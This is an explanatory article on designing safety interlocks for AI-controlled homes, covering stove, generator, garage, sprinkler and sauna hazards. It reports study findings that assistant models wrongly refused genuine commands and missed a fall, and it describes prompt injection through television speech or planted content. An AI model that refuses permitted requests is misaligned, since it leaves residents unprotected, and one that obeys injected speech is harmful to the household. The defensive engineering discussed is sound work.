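# Safety interlocks for AI-controlled homes: blocking dangerous combinations of device states

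## What an interlock is and why an AI-controlled home needs one

An interlock is a device or program that prevents a defined combination of states, no matter who or what gives the command. Factories use interlocks to keep a machine from running while its guard is open, and some cars have one that keeps the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Most homes already contain a few. For example, a microwave oven cannot heat while its door is open because switches in the door latch cut power to the part that produces the microwaves.

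That interlock covers a single appliance, but the most important interlocks in an automated home cover several at once. A subsystem is a part of the home with its own controls, such as the heating, with its thermostat, boiler and valves. A state combination is the set of states that several subsystems are in at one moment, such as oven on, exhaust fan off and kitchen window shut. Most state combinations are harmless, and some are only wasteful, like an air conditioner running beside an open window. A forbidden combination is one that the interlock must prevent. It can occur even when every device is working perfectly, as when an extractor hood runs while a wood stove burns and the windows are shut.

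An interlock can act before a device starts or while it runs. A permissive is a condition that must hold before a device may start. For example, a washing machine does not begin its cycle until the door has latched. A trip stops a running device when a condition ceases to hold, such as when someone opens a microwave door during heating. In both cases the interlock leaves the device in its safe state, and it should do the same if the interlock itself fails. A microwave's safe state is off. An electric front-door lock should let people inside get out if the power fails during a fire, so its safe state is unlocked from the inside.

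An alarm, by contrast, only warns. A carbon monoxide alarm sounds when the gas has already built up, and it does not change what the stove and the fan are doing. Somebody has to be at home, wake up, understand the alarm and respond correctly. Alarms are still well worth having, partly because they catch dangers that nobody wrote a rule for.

An instruction to a language model is not an interlock, because an interlock, such as a microwave door switch, has to work every time. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, and many newer home assistants are built around one. If a resident writes "never run the hood while the stove is lit" into the assistant's settings, that sentence becomes part of the text from which the model computes its output. It makes the unwanted command less likely, by an amount that depends on the model and sometimes on chance.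 *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models by showing them short films of scenes in a home and having them decide whether to carry out a device command, block it or ask the user. When one model that used both picture and sound was run five times with different random seeds, its decision changed in 16 of the 17 scenes. A model that used only the pictures barely varied, so not every model is this unstable.

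### Who gives the commands

Residents and their visitors still give many of the commands, by wall switch, app or voice. Amazon's *Safety Information for Using Smart Home Devices with Alexa* warns that anyone speaking to Alexa, the company's voice assistant, can operate the products connected to it.

A routine is a sequence of device commands that a time, a sensor or a person starts. It is usually stored in the hub, the central program or box that passes commands to the devices. Google's routines can be started by events such as sunrise, someone dismissing an alarm clock, the last person leaving the house or another device switching on, and guests can start most of a household's shared routines. *Knox* (Menezes, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes routines as having no conditions or branches; the hub sends one command after another, and any number of routines may run at the same time.

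Home automation routines can produce unwanted combinations without any AI. In an example from Menezes and colleagues, one routine switches on the outdoor camera and the porch light at 8 p.m., another turns the porch light off at 1 a.m. to save power, and a third turns the floodlight off after ten minutes without motion. Each routine is sensible on its own, but together they can leave the camera filming in the dark from 1 a.m. on. Whoever wrote the routine that turns off the porch light may not have considered the camera.

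Language-model assistants can issue commands that nobody wrote in advance. Home Assistant, a widely used open-source hub, lets users connect a commercial language model by entering its credentials. The model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data. The AI system consists of the learned components and the software that turns their output into device commands. Routines can also trigger an assistant. A Google routine can contain a typed command for the voice assistant, which interprets the command afresh each time the routine runs on its fixed schedule. An assistant's suggestions can also become routines. A feature of SmartThings, Samsung's home platform, suggests switching on lights and air purifiers as the user nears home. Once the user has done so, it offers to turn the same actions into a routine that runs automatically.

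Learned heating and energy controllers send individual commands that nobody asked for, and often nobody notices them. A self-adjusting thermostat works out from past days how early to start the boiler, and an energy manager may move water heating or car charging to the hours when electricity is cheap.

### From a spoken request to a relay

Suppose a resident says, "Get rid of that cooking smell." A microphone records the sentence and a speech-recognition program turns it into text, which can already introduce errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave their picture-only model a transcript of the sound, it wrongly carried out the command in 4 of the 14 scenes that called for no action. Without the transcript, it did so in at most one. They attribute this to noisy transcripts.

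The assistant's software next puts together the model's input. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, connected several language models to Home Assistant and created training examples that reproduced this input: general instructions, a list of devices, the available tools with the values each accepts, and the user's request. The model responds with a short piece of structured text that names a tool, a device and a setting, which in this case would tell the extractor hood to switch on. Ordinary software, not the model, then reads this text and sends a matching call to the hub's programming interface.

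The hub checks that the caller has permission, translates the command into a form the hood can process, and sends it over the home network. With many products, the command takes a longer route through the servers of the platform and the device's manufacturer. A small processor in the hood receives the command and sends current through the coil of a relay, a switch operated by an electromagnet. The relay's contacts close and the fan starts. The hood then reports its new state to the hub, and the assistant announces that the hood is on. Amazon advises customers to check the device itself to confirm that the action was completed.

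In this chain, the speech recogniser checks that the words are plausible, the hub checks that the credentials are valid, and the hood's processor checks that it supports the command. None of them compares "hood on" with the state of the stove and the window. Menezes and colleagues call today's home automation "best-effort only". The systems they examined neither let users state a safety condition across devices nor detect when a combination of device states breaks one. An interlock makes this comparison at a point that the command cannot bypass.

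An interlock has to be independent of the AI system it restrains. Home Assistant has a narrow interface for language models, which lets a model reach only the devices that the user has exposed to it. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez instead used a broader interface, which also manages the automations stored in the hub, because they wanted to give their models more autonomy. That is a reasonable choice for an experiment, but in a home it would give the model access to any safety rule stored as an ordinary automation, including the rules meant to restrain it.

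### How an AI system brings about a dangerous combination

The most ordinary cause is misunderstanding. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez mention a house with several robot vacuums docked on different floors, where finding the right one is harder than changing its status. If the devices were fans, choosing the wrong one could matter. Requests that involve several devices are even harder. HomeBench, a collection of 175,000 test cases for home assistants, includes a category that mixes valid and invalid instructions for several devices in one request. The best model in the benchmark's original tests got 38% of these right. Stronger models have come out since, so the figure is a poor guide to the error rate of an assistant bought today, but it does show that errors are concentrated in requests that change several devices at once. These requests are also the most likely to create a new state combination.

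An AI system may also act on prompt injections, which are words that someone has placed where the system will read or hear them and take them for a command. In a home, television speech, a note on the fridge or a conversation between two residents can have the same effect by accident. The scenes in the PromptShield Home test included seven with speech addressed to someone else and three with apparent commands from a television or a screen. The researchers estimated from the scripts, without running actual detectors, that conventional detectors, which react to a wake word, a body posture or a phrase on a screen, would have acted in all 17 scenes. The language models were much better at holding back. However, in one scene with planted content that the picture-based model had handled correctly, it wrongly acted once it received 64 or more frames of the film, because each frame then carried less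 detail.

These results all come from a few staged scenes and from models small enough to run on a single graphics card. I would not use them to estimate a failure rate for real homes, and stronger models may well do better.

The more useful finding is probably that the models were too cautious to act when they should have. Three scenes called for action, two with plain commands and one with a person who had really fallen. No model working on its own acted in any of them, and every arrangement of models missed the fall. Wrongly refusing a command can also leave devices in a dangerous combination, for example if the command was to open the window. The models were failing at the hard problem of working out who is speaking and whether they mean it. An interlock does not have to solve that problem, because it acts on the states of the devices, such as whether the window is open.

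The remaining cause is a missing fact, which can lead to a dangerous command even when the request is genuine and the AI system interprets it correctly. Menezes and colleagues describe this pattern in APEX, an earlier research system that fulfils the conditions for a command before carrying it out. For example, a home might have two rules: the air conditioner may run only with the window closed, and the window must be open while anyone bleaches the kitchen counters. If someone asks for the air conditioner during bleaching, APEX still closes the window first, because it treats the two rules separately. This satisfies the first rule but breaks the second, and leaves the air in the kitchen worse than if APEX had done nothing.

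APEX had the second rule available and failed to apply it. An AI system in a real home will often lack even the information it needs. Menezes and colleagues cite a count of more than 3,000 vendors of connected devices, and many dangerous things in a house are not connected at all. A model's device list will not show that a wood stove is lit unless someone has fitted a sensor to the stove. Better models should make fewer mistakes about what people mean, but they still cannot detect the state of a stove that nothing measures. An interlock cannot do so either, so it needs its own sensors.

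### What the platforms say about relying on their routines

Google's help page describes home automations as "for convenience only, not safety or security-critical use cases". Google tells users not to create any automation that could cause injury or harm by failing to start or stop, because automations can depend on the internet connection, the Wi-Fi, and services from both Google and the device makers. It accepts no responsibility for the results of a failure. Elsewhere, Google warns that triggers or commands might become too complex in homes with multiple devices, which may affect how automations start or stop.

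Samsung tells SmartThings users to avoid devices "which could cause damage to or loss of any property", according to Menezes and colleagues. But a SmartThings page for partner firms gives pre-heating the oven from the car as an example of what the platform can do, and an oven heating in an empty house seems capable of damaging property. Users discussed a similar conflict in *Dear SmartThings Staff*, an older thread on the SmartThings users' forum. One participant quoted earlier guidelines that told customers not to rely on sensor data for anything affecting health, safety or security, and others contrasted this with the company's promises of a complete home security system. A parent of small twins compared the product with a baby gate, arguing that people buy a gate so that they can turn their backs for a minute, and that gates at least have certification schemes.

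People still rely on routines. On Google's forum, the user Andybobandy reported that his automations failed partly or completely almost every day, although he depended on them for home security while he was at work. Failures can also cause physical harm. Menezes and colleagues cite a case in which a failed automation heated a room to 40°C. No assistant was involved, as far as their account shows, but an assistant that sends commands through the same hub and services has their weaknesses as well as its own.

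The disclaimers are honest, but they tell residents what not to build without offering an alternative. The closest thing to one is the set of conditions in Google's newer automation editor, which let a user make an automation depend on the state of another device. Google prints the same warning there. Such a condition works like a permissive, but only for the automation that contains it. It does not restrict a second automation that lacks the condition, a guest using a voice command, or an assistant that switches on the hood directly.

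## Dangerous combinations and how to write them as rules

A rule that holds for every command has to refer to device states, and whoever writes it has to know which combinations are dangerous and why. The five combinations below involve fumes, electricity, water and heat, and each needs a slightly different rule.

### The hood, the fire and the closed window

An open-flued fire takes its air from the room and sends its fumes up a flue. The fumes are driven out only by the draught, a weak suction that arises because hot gas is lighter than the cold air outside. The strength of the draught is roughly the height of the flue, times the difference in density, times the acceleration due to gravity. For a flue five metres high, with gases averaging 150°C and outdoor air at 5°C, the draught is about 21 pascals, or one five-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. If the air in the same flue is only at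 a room temperature of 20°C, the draught is about 3 pascals.

An extractor hood that vents outdoors removes air from the house, and the same amount must come in to replace it. Air enters easily through an open window, but if everything is shut it can only come through cracks, and the pressure in the room falls until enough gets through. If the pressure falls by more than the draught in a fire's flue, fumes spill into the room. If it falls further, outdoor air flows down the flue and all of the fire's exhaust ends up indoors.

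The hood removes far more air than the stove needs. The Hessisches Ministerium für Wirtschaft, Energie, Verkehr und Wohnen's *Begründung zur Verordnung über Feuerungsanlagen und Brennstofflagerung* (2021), the official commentary on the fireplace regulation of the German state of Hesse, puts the air needed by a solid-fuel room stove at 12.5 cubic metres per kilogram of fuel. A stove burning two kilograms of wood an hour needs 25 cubic metres of air an hour, while even a modest hood fan moving 60 litres a second removes 216 cubic metres an hour. The commentary adds that buildings are now so airtight that designers can no longer assume a sufficient air supply.

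The most detailed measurements are in *Extract fan flow rates resulting in spillage* (Shepherd, 1993). Shepherd ran two gas boilers and an oil boiler in the kitchen of a British test house with the kitchen door shut. In 305 tests, he started with a cold flue, ran the fan fast enough to pull outdoor air down it, lit the gas boiler, and slowed the fan until the fumes began to rise properly. When the wind was below 6 metres a second, every combination of gas boiler and flue spilled fumes at a fan flow of 60 litres a second or less, which is lower than a typical domestic fan produces. A few spilled when the pressure in the room had dropped by only 2 pascals. In another 64 tests, he let the boiler heat the flue before turning the fan up, and spillage began at pressure drops between 8.5 and 20 pascals. The most dangerous sequence is therefore lighting a boiler under a cold flue while the fan is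 already running.

The oil boiler, which had its own fan to force air through the burner, never spilled, even at 200 pascals. The carbon monoxide readings were fairly low, at most 15 parts per million, when the British short-term exposure limit was 300. But the boilers were new and properly adjusted, and Shepherd warned that older ones could do worse. He did not test wood stoves, whose smouldering embers can give off a lot of carbon monoxide.

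Carbon monoxide is dangerous because it replaces oxygen in the blood and is invisible and odourless. An old leaflet from HSE, Britain's health and safety regulator, warns that it can kill within hours and that sleepers do not notice the early symptoms. HSE put deaths from badly installed or maintained gas appliances and flues at about 30 a year, and Shepherd gave about 40 for gas appliances. Both figures are too old to describe Britain today, and neither separates the deaths in which a fan played a part.

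Distance between an extract fan and a combustion appliance gives little protection. The Scottish Government's *Building Standards technical handbook 2017* warns that a fan can cause spillage from an appliance in a different room, and Shepherd mentions reported cases from flats with gas fires.

### Four more combinations

During a power cut, a resident may connect a portable generator to the household wiring. If the main breaker, the switch between the house and the street, is still closed, current flows into the grid. *Worker Safety in a Power Outage*, a fact sheet from the US public health agency CDC, explains that the transformer that normally lowers the voltage for the house then works in reverse and raises it. Repair crews can then touch a live line they believe is dead.

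*Tree Trimmer Crew Leader Dies When He Contacts Energized Powerline*, a report by NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, describes a death in Puerto Rico. The utility had switched off the lines, but a petrol station was running its pumps from a generator without having opened its main breaker, so current from the generator reached the lines. NIOSH also investigated the death of a lineman with 19 years' experience, reported to it in September 1989, and traced the current to a portable generator. In an automated home, an energy manager that controls both the main breaker and the generator breaker could close both in a fraction of a second and create the same hazard.

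A car engine running in a closed garage fills it with exhaust. A cold petrol engine is especially dangerous because its catalytic converter, which removes most of the carbon monoxide, does not work until hot. In a garage holding 50 cubic metres of air, 15 litres of pure carbon monoxide are enough to reach 300 parts per million. The gas can also seep into the house through a connecting door. If the carmaker offers remote start by app or voice, the engine can start with nobody in the garage. A portable generator running in the garage has the same effect, and OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists carbon monoxide from the exhaust among the main hazards of generators.

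A leak valve shuts off the water when a sensor on the floor gets wet. This is normally sensible, but in some homes the same pipe also feeds fire sprinklers. When heat from a fire opens a sprinkler head, the water soon reaches the floor and wets the sensor. The valve then shuts, and the sprinkler stops while the fire is still burning.

It is dangerous to start a sauna heater remotely without knowing what is on or above it. A towel hung over the stones to dry, for example, can catch fire once the heater is hot. Nobody can put anything there without opening the door, so if the door has been open at any time since the last inspection, that is a reason to refuse a remote start, even if the door is now shut.

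### Writing the hood rule

The first step is to list the devices and define their states. Three yes-or-no values are enough for the hood: H means the hood is on, F means the fire is burning, and W means the window is open. Each definition needs care, because a rule with correct logic still fails if it relies on a badly chosen measurement.

H should include every fan that blows air out of the connected rooms, because an interlock that checks only the hood would miss a tumble dryer, which can do the same damage. Bavaria's *Aufstellung von Feuerstätten, Gasleitungsanlagen*, a section of that state's fireplace regulation, names ventilation systems and vented tumble dryers as well as extractor hoods. The Government of Western Australia's *Testing guidance* for gas appliances has inspectors shut the outside doors and windows and switch on all extraction fans before they look for spillage.

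F has to remain true until the embers are out. In *Einrichtung zur Sicherung des Betriebs einer luftabsaugenden Anlage*, a patent application for this kind of interlock, Rost (2010) puts a temperature sensor in the firebox and treats any reading below 30°C as proof that there is no fire. This threshold is cautious because a firebox stays warm long after the flames have gone. On a very hot day, the sensor might falsely indicate a fire, but that would only stop the hood until someone opens a window. Where several fires share a flue, F should cover all of them, because fumes from a lit stove can come out through a cold one.

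W has to mean that the window is open wide enough. Shepherd fitted air bricks (permanent ventilation openings in the wall) of up to 120 square centimetres, and larger openings generally let the fan run faster before fumes spilled. But after he sealed some of the cracks in the kitchen, the smaller gas boiler spilled fumes with the fan moving less than 60 litres of air a second, even with the largest opening. A window open by a finger's width may therefore not be enough, and an installer has to measure the pressure in the room to find the necessary width.

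Three yes-or-no values give eight combinations. The table shows what happens in each, assuming that the stove has an adequate air supply when no fan is running. The last two columns compare an exact rule, which blocks only the dangerous combination, with a simpler rule that allows the hood to run only if the window is open.

| Hood on (H) | Fire burning (F) | Window open (W) | What happens | Exact rule | Simpler rule |
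|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | nothing | allowed | allowed |
| no | no | yes | the room airs | allowed | allowed |
| no | yes | no | fumes rise up the flue | allowed | allowed |
| no | yes | yes | fumes rise up the flue | allowed | allowed |
| yes | no | no | air enters through cracks and the cold flue | allowed | blocked |
| yes | no | yes | air enters through the window | allowed | allowed |
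| yes | yes | no | fumes enter the room | **forbidden** | blocked |
| yes | yes | yes | air enters through the window and fumes rise | allowed | allowed |

The forbidden combination is H and F and not W. This is logically equivalent to a permission: the hood may run only if there is no fire or the window is open. The permission is easier to build because it specifies what must be true before the hood gets power.

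Menezes and colleagues designed a small language in which residents can write such rules. The hood rule would read roughly "IF (hood==ON AND stove==BURNING) THEN window==OPEN". Their program turns any rule of the form "if A then B" into "not A, or B" before checking it. The language can also express counts, as in one example that allows at most two of three garden sprinklers to run at once because the water pressure is too low for all three.

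Each added yes-or-no value doubles the number of combinations, so a table like this one soon becomes too long to check by eye. With three values, it is still the best tool because anyone in the household can read every line and object to any they disagree with.

### Which device the interlock should stop

The rule says which combination must not occur, but it leaves open what should happen when the combination is about to occur. A house can enter the forbidden combination in three ways, one for each value that changes last:

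- The stove is burning, the window is shut, and someone switches on the hood.
- The hood is running, the window is shut, and someone lights the stove.
- The hood is running, the stove is burning, and someone shuts the window.

A permissive on the hood prevents only the first, because it checks the fire and the window only when the hood starts. Suppose a resident is cooking with the hood on, which the permissive correctly allowed because the stove was cold. Someone later lights the stove with a match, so there is no command for the hub to check. This is also the worst case in Shepherd's experiments, a cold flue with the fan already running. The interlock therefore also needs a trip, which cuts the hood's power as soon as the sensors report both a fire and a closed window, regardless of which came first.

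The trip has to act on the hood, which stops when its power is cut, because a wood fire can't be switched off. The Hessisches Ministerium points out that solid fuel already in the firebox keeps burning after the supply of fuel has stopped. Pouring water on it would fill the room with steam and ash and could crack the stove.

A motor that opens the window would also end the forbidden combination, and the cook could still use the hood. But a motor needs power and can jam, and a window that opens by itself may let in rain or a burglar. Opening the window may also break another rule, just as APEX broke one by closing the window during bleaching. A motorised window can be a useful extra if the hood stays off until the contact confirms that the window is open.

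The trip's sensor reacts only at 30°C, after the fire has begun to warm the firebox, and some smoke may already have entered the room by then. Once the hood stops, the pressure recovers and the draught can establish itself, so the exposure should be short. A resident can avoid it by switching the hood off before lighting the fire, but the interlock is needed in case they forget.

In one version of Rost's design, the stove sensor's transmitter sends a release signal while the firebox is cold and stops sending it when the firebox warms up. In the other, the transmitter sends a blocking signal when the firebox warms up. The two versions behave alike until the transmitter's battery runs out. The hood then stops in the first version unless the window is open, but in the second it keeps running even when the stove is lit. A rule written as a permission leads naturally to the first version, whose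 safe state doesn't depend on a working transmitter.

### Leaving out the fire sensor

The simpler rule, "hood only if the window is open", blocks the same dangerous combination. Rost describes it as the existing kind of device that he wanted to improve on. It needs one contact on the window and no sensor in the stove, where heat could make it fail. It also has no temperature threshold to set and no delay when the stove is lit. The permissive and the trip are still necessary, but the trip only has to detect somebody shutting the window.

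This rule also blocks the fifth row of the table, where the hood runs with the stove cold and the window shut. Somebody who cooks in January without lighting the stove has to open the window and lose heat, even though this makes them no safer from the stove. Some people will put up with that, but others will leave the hood off. According to PHPI's *Extractor fans key for CO safety, says GST*, a trade-press report on a modelling study by University College London, using an extractor fan while cooking considerably reduced the risk of carbon monoxide poisoning in English homes. Annoyed residents may also defeat the window contact with a spare magnet, which would stop the interlock from protecting anyone.

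The choice depends on how often the harmless case comes up. If the stove burns every winter evening, the simpler rule rarely blocks anything the exact one would allow, so I would use the simpler rule. If people light the stove only a few times a year, the simpler rule would block them needlessly almost every day of the heating season. The fire sensor is then probably worth its cost, because people are more likely to leave the interlock alone if it doesn't get in their way for no reason.

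### Rules for the other four combinations

The number of ways into the forbidden combination also determines what the other rules need. The generator is the easiest case. Its two breakers have four combinations, and only "both closed" is forbidden. The house can reach that combination only if somebody closes one breaker while the other is already closed. A sliding plate that physically blocks the second breaker prevents this in either order, so two permissives are enough and no trip is needed.

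The garage is harder because the interlock may have no control over the engine. It can refuse a remote start while the garage door is shut, and it can refuse to close the door while the engine runs, if it has a sensor to detect that. A driver who starts the engine with the key bypasses both checks. Unless the car accepts a stop command, the interlock can then only open the garage door, which may jam and does not remove gas that has already reached the house. A carbon monoxide alarm is a good addition to the interlock here.

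The leak valve must not be shut during a fire, because that can cut off water to the sprinklers. *IOTSAFE*, a paper by Ding, Hu and Cheng on a research system presented in 2021, includes a rule that shuts the valve when a sensor detects a leak and there is no smoke. This prevents water from the sprinklers from triggering a shutoff, provided that the smoke detector works. The rule does not help if a dripping washing machine causes the valve to shut in the morning and a fire starts that night. Another rule in the paper opens a water valve when there is smoke, but a third closes one whenever the floor is wet, so a house that used both would need to give one priority. A plumber can avoid the problem by fitting the leak valve on a branch that does not feed the sprinklers.

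The sauna rule differs from the others because it depends on a past event. The language of Menezes and colleagues cannot express time, since its rules describe device states that must hold at every moment. The solution is to record the past event as a present state, D, which means "door opened since the last inspection". Opening the door sets D to true, and only a button beside the sauna, pressed by someone who has looked at the heater and shut the door, sets it back to false. The rule is then an ordinary permissive that blocks remote start while D is true. D must survive a power cut, and it should default to true whenever its value is in doubt. An app must not be able to reset D, or an AI system trying to be helpful could do so without anyone having checked the heater.

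### Finding interactions by experiment

Rules like these come from accidents and from engineers' knowledge of particular devices. IoTSafe, a system built by Ding and colleagues, instead looks for links between devices in the actual home. A heater and a window may share no software, but when the heater warms the room, a temperature sensor can trigger an app that opens the window. Ding and colleagues call this a physical interaction.

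IoTSafe first reads the code of the home's SmartThings apps and lists every interaction that seems possible given the apps' triggers and actions and the rooms the devices are in. It then tests the devices by switching on one in a room while the others stay off, waiting for at least one report from the relevant sensor, and comparing the change with the sensor's normal fluctuation. For slow effects such as heating, it also waits after switching the device off. Running tests in several rooms at once cut the testing time in the largest set-up from 215 to 120 minutes.

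The researchers tested seven groups of apps and devices in single rooms and a three-room home, with 33 devices of 23 types in all. In the largest group, which had 21 apps, analysis of the code predicted 130 possible interactions, and IoTSafe found 39 real ones. The paper reports this as 39 out of 130, but its own breakdown lists 17 of the 39 as interactions the code analysis had missed. By that count, only 22 of the 130 predictions were real. The code analysis predicted many links that did not exist, such as a heater setting off the smoke sensor, and missed real ones, such as a coffee machine affecting the humidity.

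IoTSafe uses these measurements to predict temperature, humidity and similar values. Its simplest heating model multiplies a heater's power by its running time, then divides by a factor for the room's volume and the properties of air. If the prediction breaks one of the household's rules, IoTSafe switches the device off early. It also adds a check to each app, so the app must get a server's approval before sending a command.

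Acting early matters because many cheap sensors report only every 8 to 60 minutes and a heater keeps warming the room after it is switched off. In one trial, a malicious app kept the heaters running despite a rule that the room should stay below 80°F (27°C). Without prediction, the rule took effect about 11 minutes late. The room reached 84°F (29°C) after the heaters were off and stayed hot for 75 minutes. With prediction, IoTSafe switched the heater off 18 minutes earlier and avoided the high temperature. A trip on a slow process therefore needs either a limit set well before the point of harm or a forecast that triggers it early enough.

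In the largest group, IoTSafe predicted 49 of the 55 sensor reports above 80°F in time. The paper also reports 7 misses, which would bring the total to 56, not 55. Its headline accuracy of 96% counts 53 successes, including four warnings that count only because the researchers allowed a three-minute delay. Without those four, the rate is 89%. Predictions 15 minutes ahead were off by 1°F on average, and those 45 minutes ahead by 3.3°F. The model doesn't include the weather or what people do in the house, so errors could well be larger in an occupied home.

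IoTSafe would probably not have found the danger of running the hood while the stove is burning. It tests one device at a time, and a hood does no harm when the stove is cold. It also leaves out devices that are risky to test, and it did not measure air pressure. Some of its ready-made rules could create the danger in a house with a wood stove. One switches on a vent when the room gets too warm, and another shuts the windows when everybody has left. If the vent blows air outdoors and the family goes out while the stove is still burning, these rules can leave the vent running with the windows shut.

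The experiments are more useful for checking what a sensor measures. Ding and colleagues describe a rule that allows windows to open only when someone is at home, which the system determines with a motion sensor. An attacker starts the robot vacuum, the sensor detects its movement, and the home switches to occupied mode. If the attacker then turns up the heating, an app opens a window while the house is empty. IoTSafe detected the link between the vacuum and the motion sensor and prompted the user to add a condition to the rule. The same check is worth making for H, F and W. A thermometer meant to detect the fire could be close enough to the oven to react to cooking, and a contact sensor on the wrong half of a double window could report the window shut while the other half is open.

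## Interlocks built in hardware

A piece of metal can enforce the generator rule without sensors, software or electricity. The interlocks for the hood, microwave oven and water heater need electrical switches, and their designers have to allow for broken wires and stuck contacts.

### A plate between two breakers

With a generator interlock kit, the generator feeds the house through its own breaker in the ordinary breaker panel. A steel or plastic plate slides between the handles of that breaker and the main breaker. While both handles are off, the plate can slide either way. Once one is on, it holds the plate in the path of the other, so the second breaker can't be switched on.

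During a power cut, a resident switches off the main breaker, slides the interlock plate into the space where its handle was, and switches on the generator breaker. Nobody can switch the main breaker on again without switching the generator breaker off, so no current from the generator reaches the power lines in the street.

The plate works the same way whether a hand or a motor pushes the handle. If an energy manager operates the breakers through motors and sends the wrong command, the motor stalls against the plate. The plate blocks only handles, so a breaker that could close its contacts electronically while its handle was off would defeat it.

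Many of these plates sit on the panel's cover, and anyone who takes the cover off can close both breakers. Eaton and Siemens make versions that attach to the breakers and stay in place when the cover is removed. Someone also has to be at home to move the plate, and while the main breaker is off the household can't easily tell when the grid is back. To change over automatically, a home needs a transfer switch, a more expensive device that connects the house to either the grid or the generator.

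### A window contact in the hood's supply

The simplest wired interlock for the hood has two circuits. One carries mains current from the fuse box to the hood through a relay's contact. The other carries a small current from a power supply through a switch on the window and the relay's coil. When the window is open, the switch is closed, so current flows through the coil and the relay connects the hood to the mains. When the window is shut, the switch opens, the current stops, and a spring opens the relay's contact, cutting power to the hood. The same circuit therefore acts as both a permissive and a trip. A command from the hub has no effect while the window is shut, because the hood's processor has no power.

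*Abluft-Sicherheitsschalter vom Typ "BL110K", "BL110Ki" und "BL110Ki 2.0"* (2024), an approval from Germany's institute for building technology (DIBt), covers a device of this kind until April 2026. The window switch has a magnet and two reed contacts, thin metal tongues that a magnet can move. While the window is shut, the magnet holds both contacts open. When the window opens far enough, the contacts close and two relays switch on, each with its own driver circuit. The device has no fire sensor, so it enforces the simpler rule that the hood runs only with the window open.

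The approval also has a formula for how far the window must open, which amounts to an area of 75 square centimetres plus 1.875 square centimetres for every cubic metre of air the fan removes in an hour. For the modest hood fan that moves 216 cubic metres an hour, the area is 480 square centimetres, four times the largest opening in Shepherd's tests. Dividing the area by the window's height plus its width gives the gap, which is 2.4 centimetres for a window of 120 by 80 centimetres.

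The air supply must also keep the pressure drop in the home to 4 pascals or less. In Shepherd's tests, warm flues withstood at least twice that, but a few cold ones spilled fumes at 2 pascals. The limit may therefore be too high when somebody lights a fire with the fan already running, although Shepherd tested gas boilers, not stoves.

DIBt forbids the device on windows with an outside blind unless something stops the blind from closing completely. In an automated home, a routine may fully lower the blinds at dusk. The contact would still register an open window, but hardly any air would come in.

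### What happens when a part fails

If a wire to the window switch breaks, the coil loses current, just as it does when the window is shut. The hood stops, which is annoying but safe.

A short circuit is more dangerous. If the window frame crushes the cable and the two wires touch, current bypasses the switch, and the simple circuit keeps the hood running whether the window is open or shut. The approved device must cut the hood's power then too. A common way to detect a short circuit is to put a resistor at the far end of the cable. A break then reduces the current to zero, while a short circuit raises it above normal. Under the approval, the factory must test at least one device from each series every production day, simulating a missing sensor, a broken wire and a short circuit.

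DIBt's *Kabel-Abluftsteuerungen vom Typ "KDS 110 und KDS 210"* (2018), an older approval that has since expired, covers a device with the opposite arrangement. Its contacts are closed when the window is shut and open when the window is open, so a broken wire would by itself look like an open window and release the hood. The device passes the same fault tests only because its control box can detect the break, whereas the other device's contact arrangement is enough to make a break safe.

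A relay contact can also weld shut when the spark from switching a motor melts its surfaces and they stick together. The spring can't pull them apart, so the hood keeps running after the window has closed. With two relay contacts in series in the supply, both have to weld before this happens. But nobody notices the first weld, because the second relay still stops the hood. Only testing each relay separately would find it.

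If the power fails, the hood stops and the relay opens. When the power returns, the relay closes only if the window is open. Eltako's radio-controlled switches for hoods use a different kind of relay, which needs current only to change position. This relay keeps its position during a power cut, and the device switches it off when the power returns. That gives the right result but depends on working electronics, whereas the simple circuit needs only a spring.

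None of these designs handles a lost magnet well. If the magnet drops off the window frame, the contacts move as they do when the window opens, so the hood can run with the window shut. A circuit that detects broken wires misses this fault because the wiring is intact. The 2018 approval requires the installer to attach the magnet so that nobody can remove it without a tool.

### When loss of current should stop the device, and when it should not

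Broken wires, loose screws, flat batteries, blown fuses and pulled plugs all stop the current in a circuit. Engineers therefore design interlocks so that the device can run only while current flows through the interlock circuit. Any of these faults then stops the device, and the circuit doesn't need to identify which one occurred. The drawback is that the device sometimes stops unnecessarily.

The opposite arrangement stops a device only when it receives a signal. In July 2026 Home Assistant announced that its hub could connect to FireAvert's shut-offs, which cut the power or gas to a stove when they detect the sound of a smoke alarm. They keep working if the home network fails, and they need no battery of their own. But if the smoke alarm has a flat battery, the shut-off detects nothing and the stove stays on. Such a device is useful because it needs no wiring to the alarm, and it is much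 better than no shut-off, but someone has to keep testing the alarm.

Switching off is the wrong safe state for a device that prevents a hazard. Some wood-fired boilers rely on an electric pump to carry heat to the radiators. If an interlock stops the pump, the wood keeps burning and the water in the boiler may boil. The system therefore needs a way to lose heat without electricity, such as a radiator placed so that hot water rises into it without a pump.

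The leak valve is another exception if the same pipe feeds fire sprinklers. A spring should hold this valve open and current should close it, so that a power cut during a fire leaves the sprinklers with water. But then a broken wire disables the leak protection without anyone noticing. To detect a break, the wire can carry a constant test current too weak to move the valve, with an alarm that sounds if the current stops.

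Sometimes a device can cause harm whether it is on or off. A gas boiler with a blocked flue can kill people with carbon monoxide if it keeps running, but if it stops during a hard frost, the pipes may burst within days. The interlock should stop the boiler, because frost mainly damages the house, and alert someone who can come and repair it.

### The door switches of a microwave oven

US law on microwave ovens addresses faults such as a hidden weld in one of two relays. The federal rule 21 CFR 1030.10 (eCFR, *Microwave ovens*) applies to ovens made after 6 October 1971. Each oven must have at least two working interlocks that prevent it from producing microwaves when someone can reach inside. No single mechanical or electrical component failure may disable all of them.

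At least one interlock on a microwave oven must be out of reach of fingers and of any object that can be inserted 10 centimetres in a straight line. If that interlock is magnetic, a test magnet that can lift at least 4.5 kilograms must not be able to operate it when held against the outside of the oven. The rule also requires the primary interlock to keep microwave leakage, measured 5 centimetres from the oven, within 1 milliwatt per square centimetre before sale and 5 milliwatts afterwards. The secondary interlock must keep leakage within 5 milliwatts per square centimetre.

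The oven must also monitor one or both of these interlocks. If a monitored interlock fails, the oven has to stop working and remain unusable until someone repairs it, and the failure must not disable the monitoring. The rule leaves the method to the manufacturer. A common one uses a third switch, connected across the supply to the transformer that powers the microwave source:

1. While the door is shut, the interlock switches are closed and the monitor switch is open. The transformer can receive current.
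2. As the door opens, the interlock switches open first and cut the supply.
3. The monitor switch then closes. Normally nothing happens, because there is no current left to flow through it.
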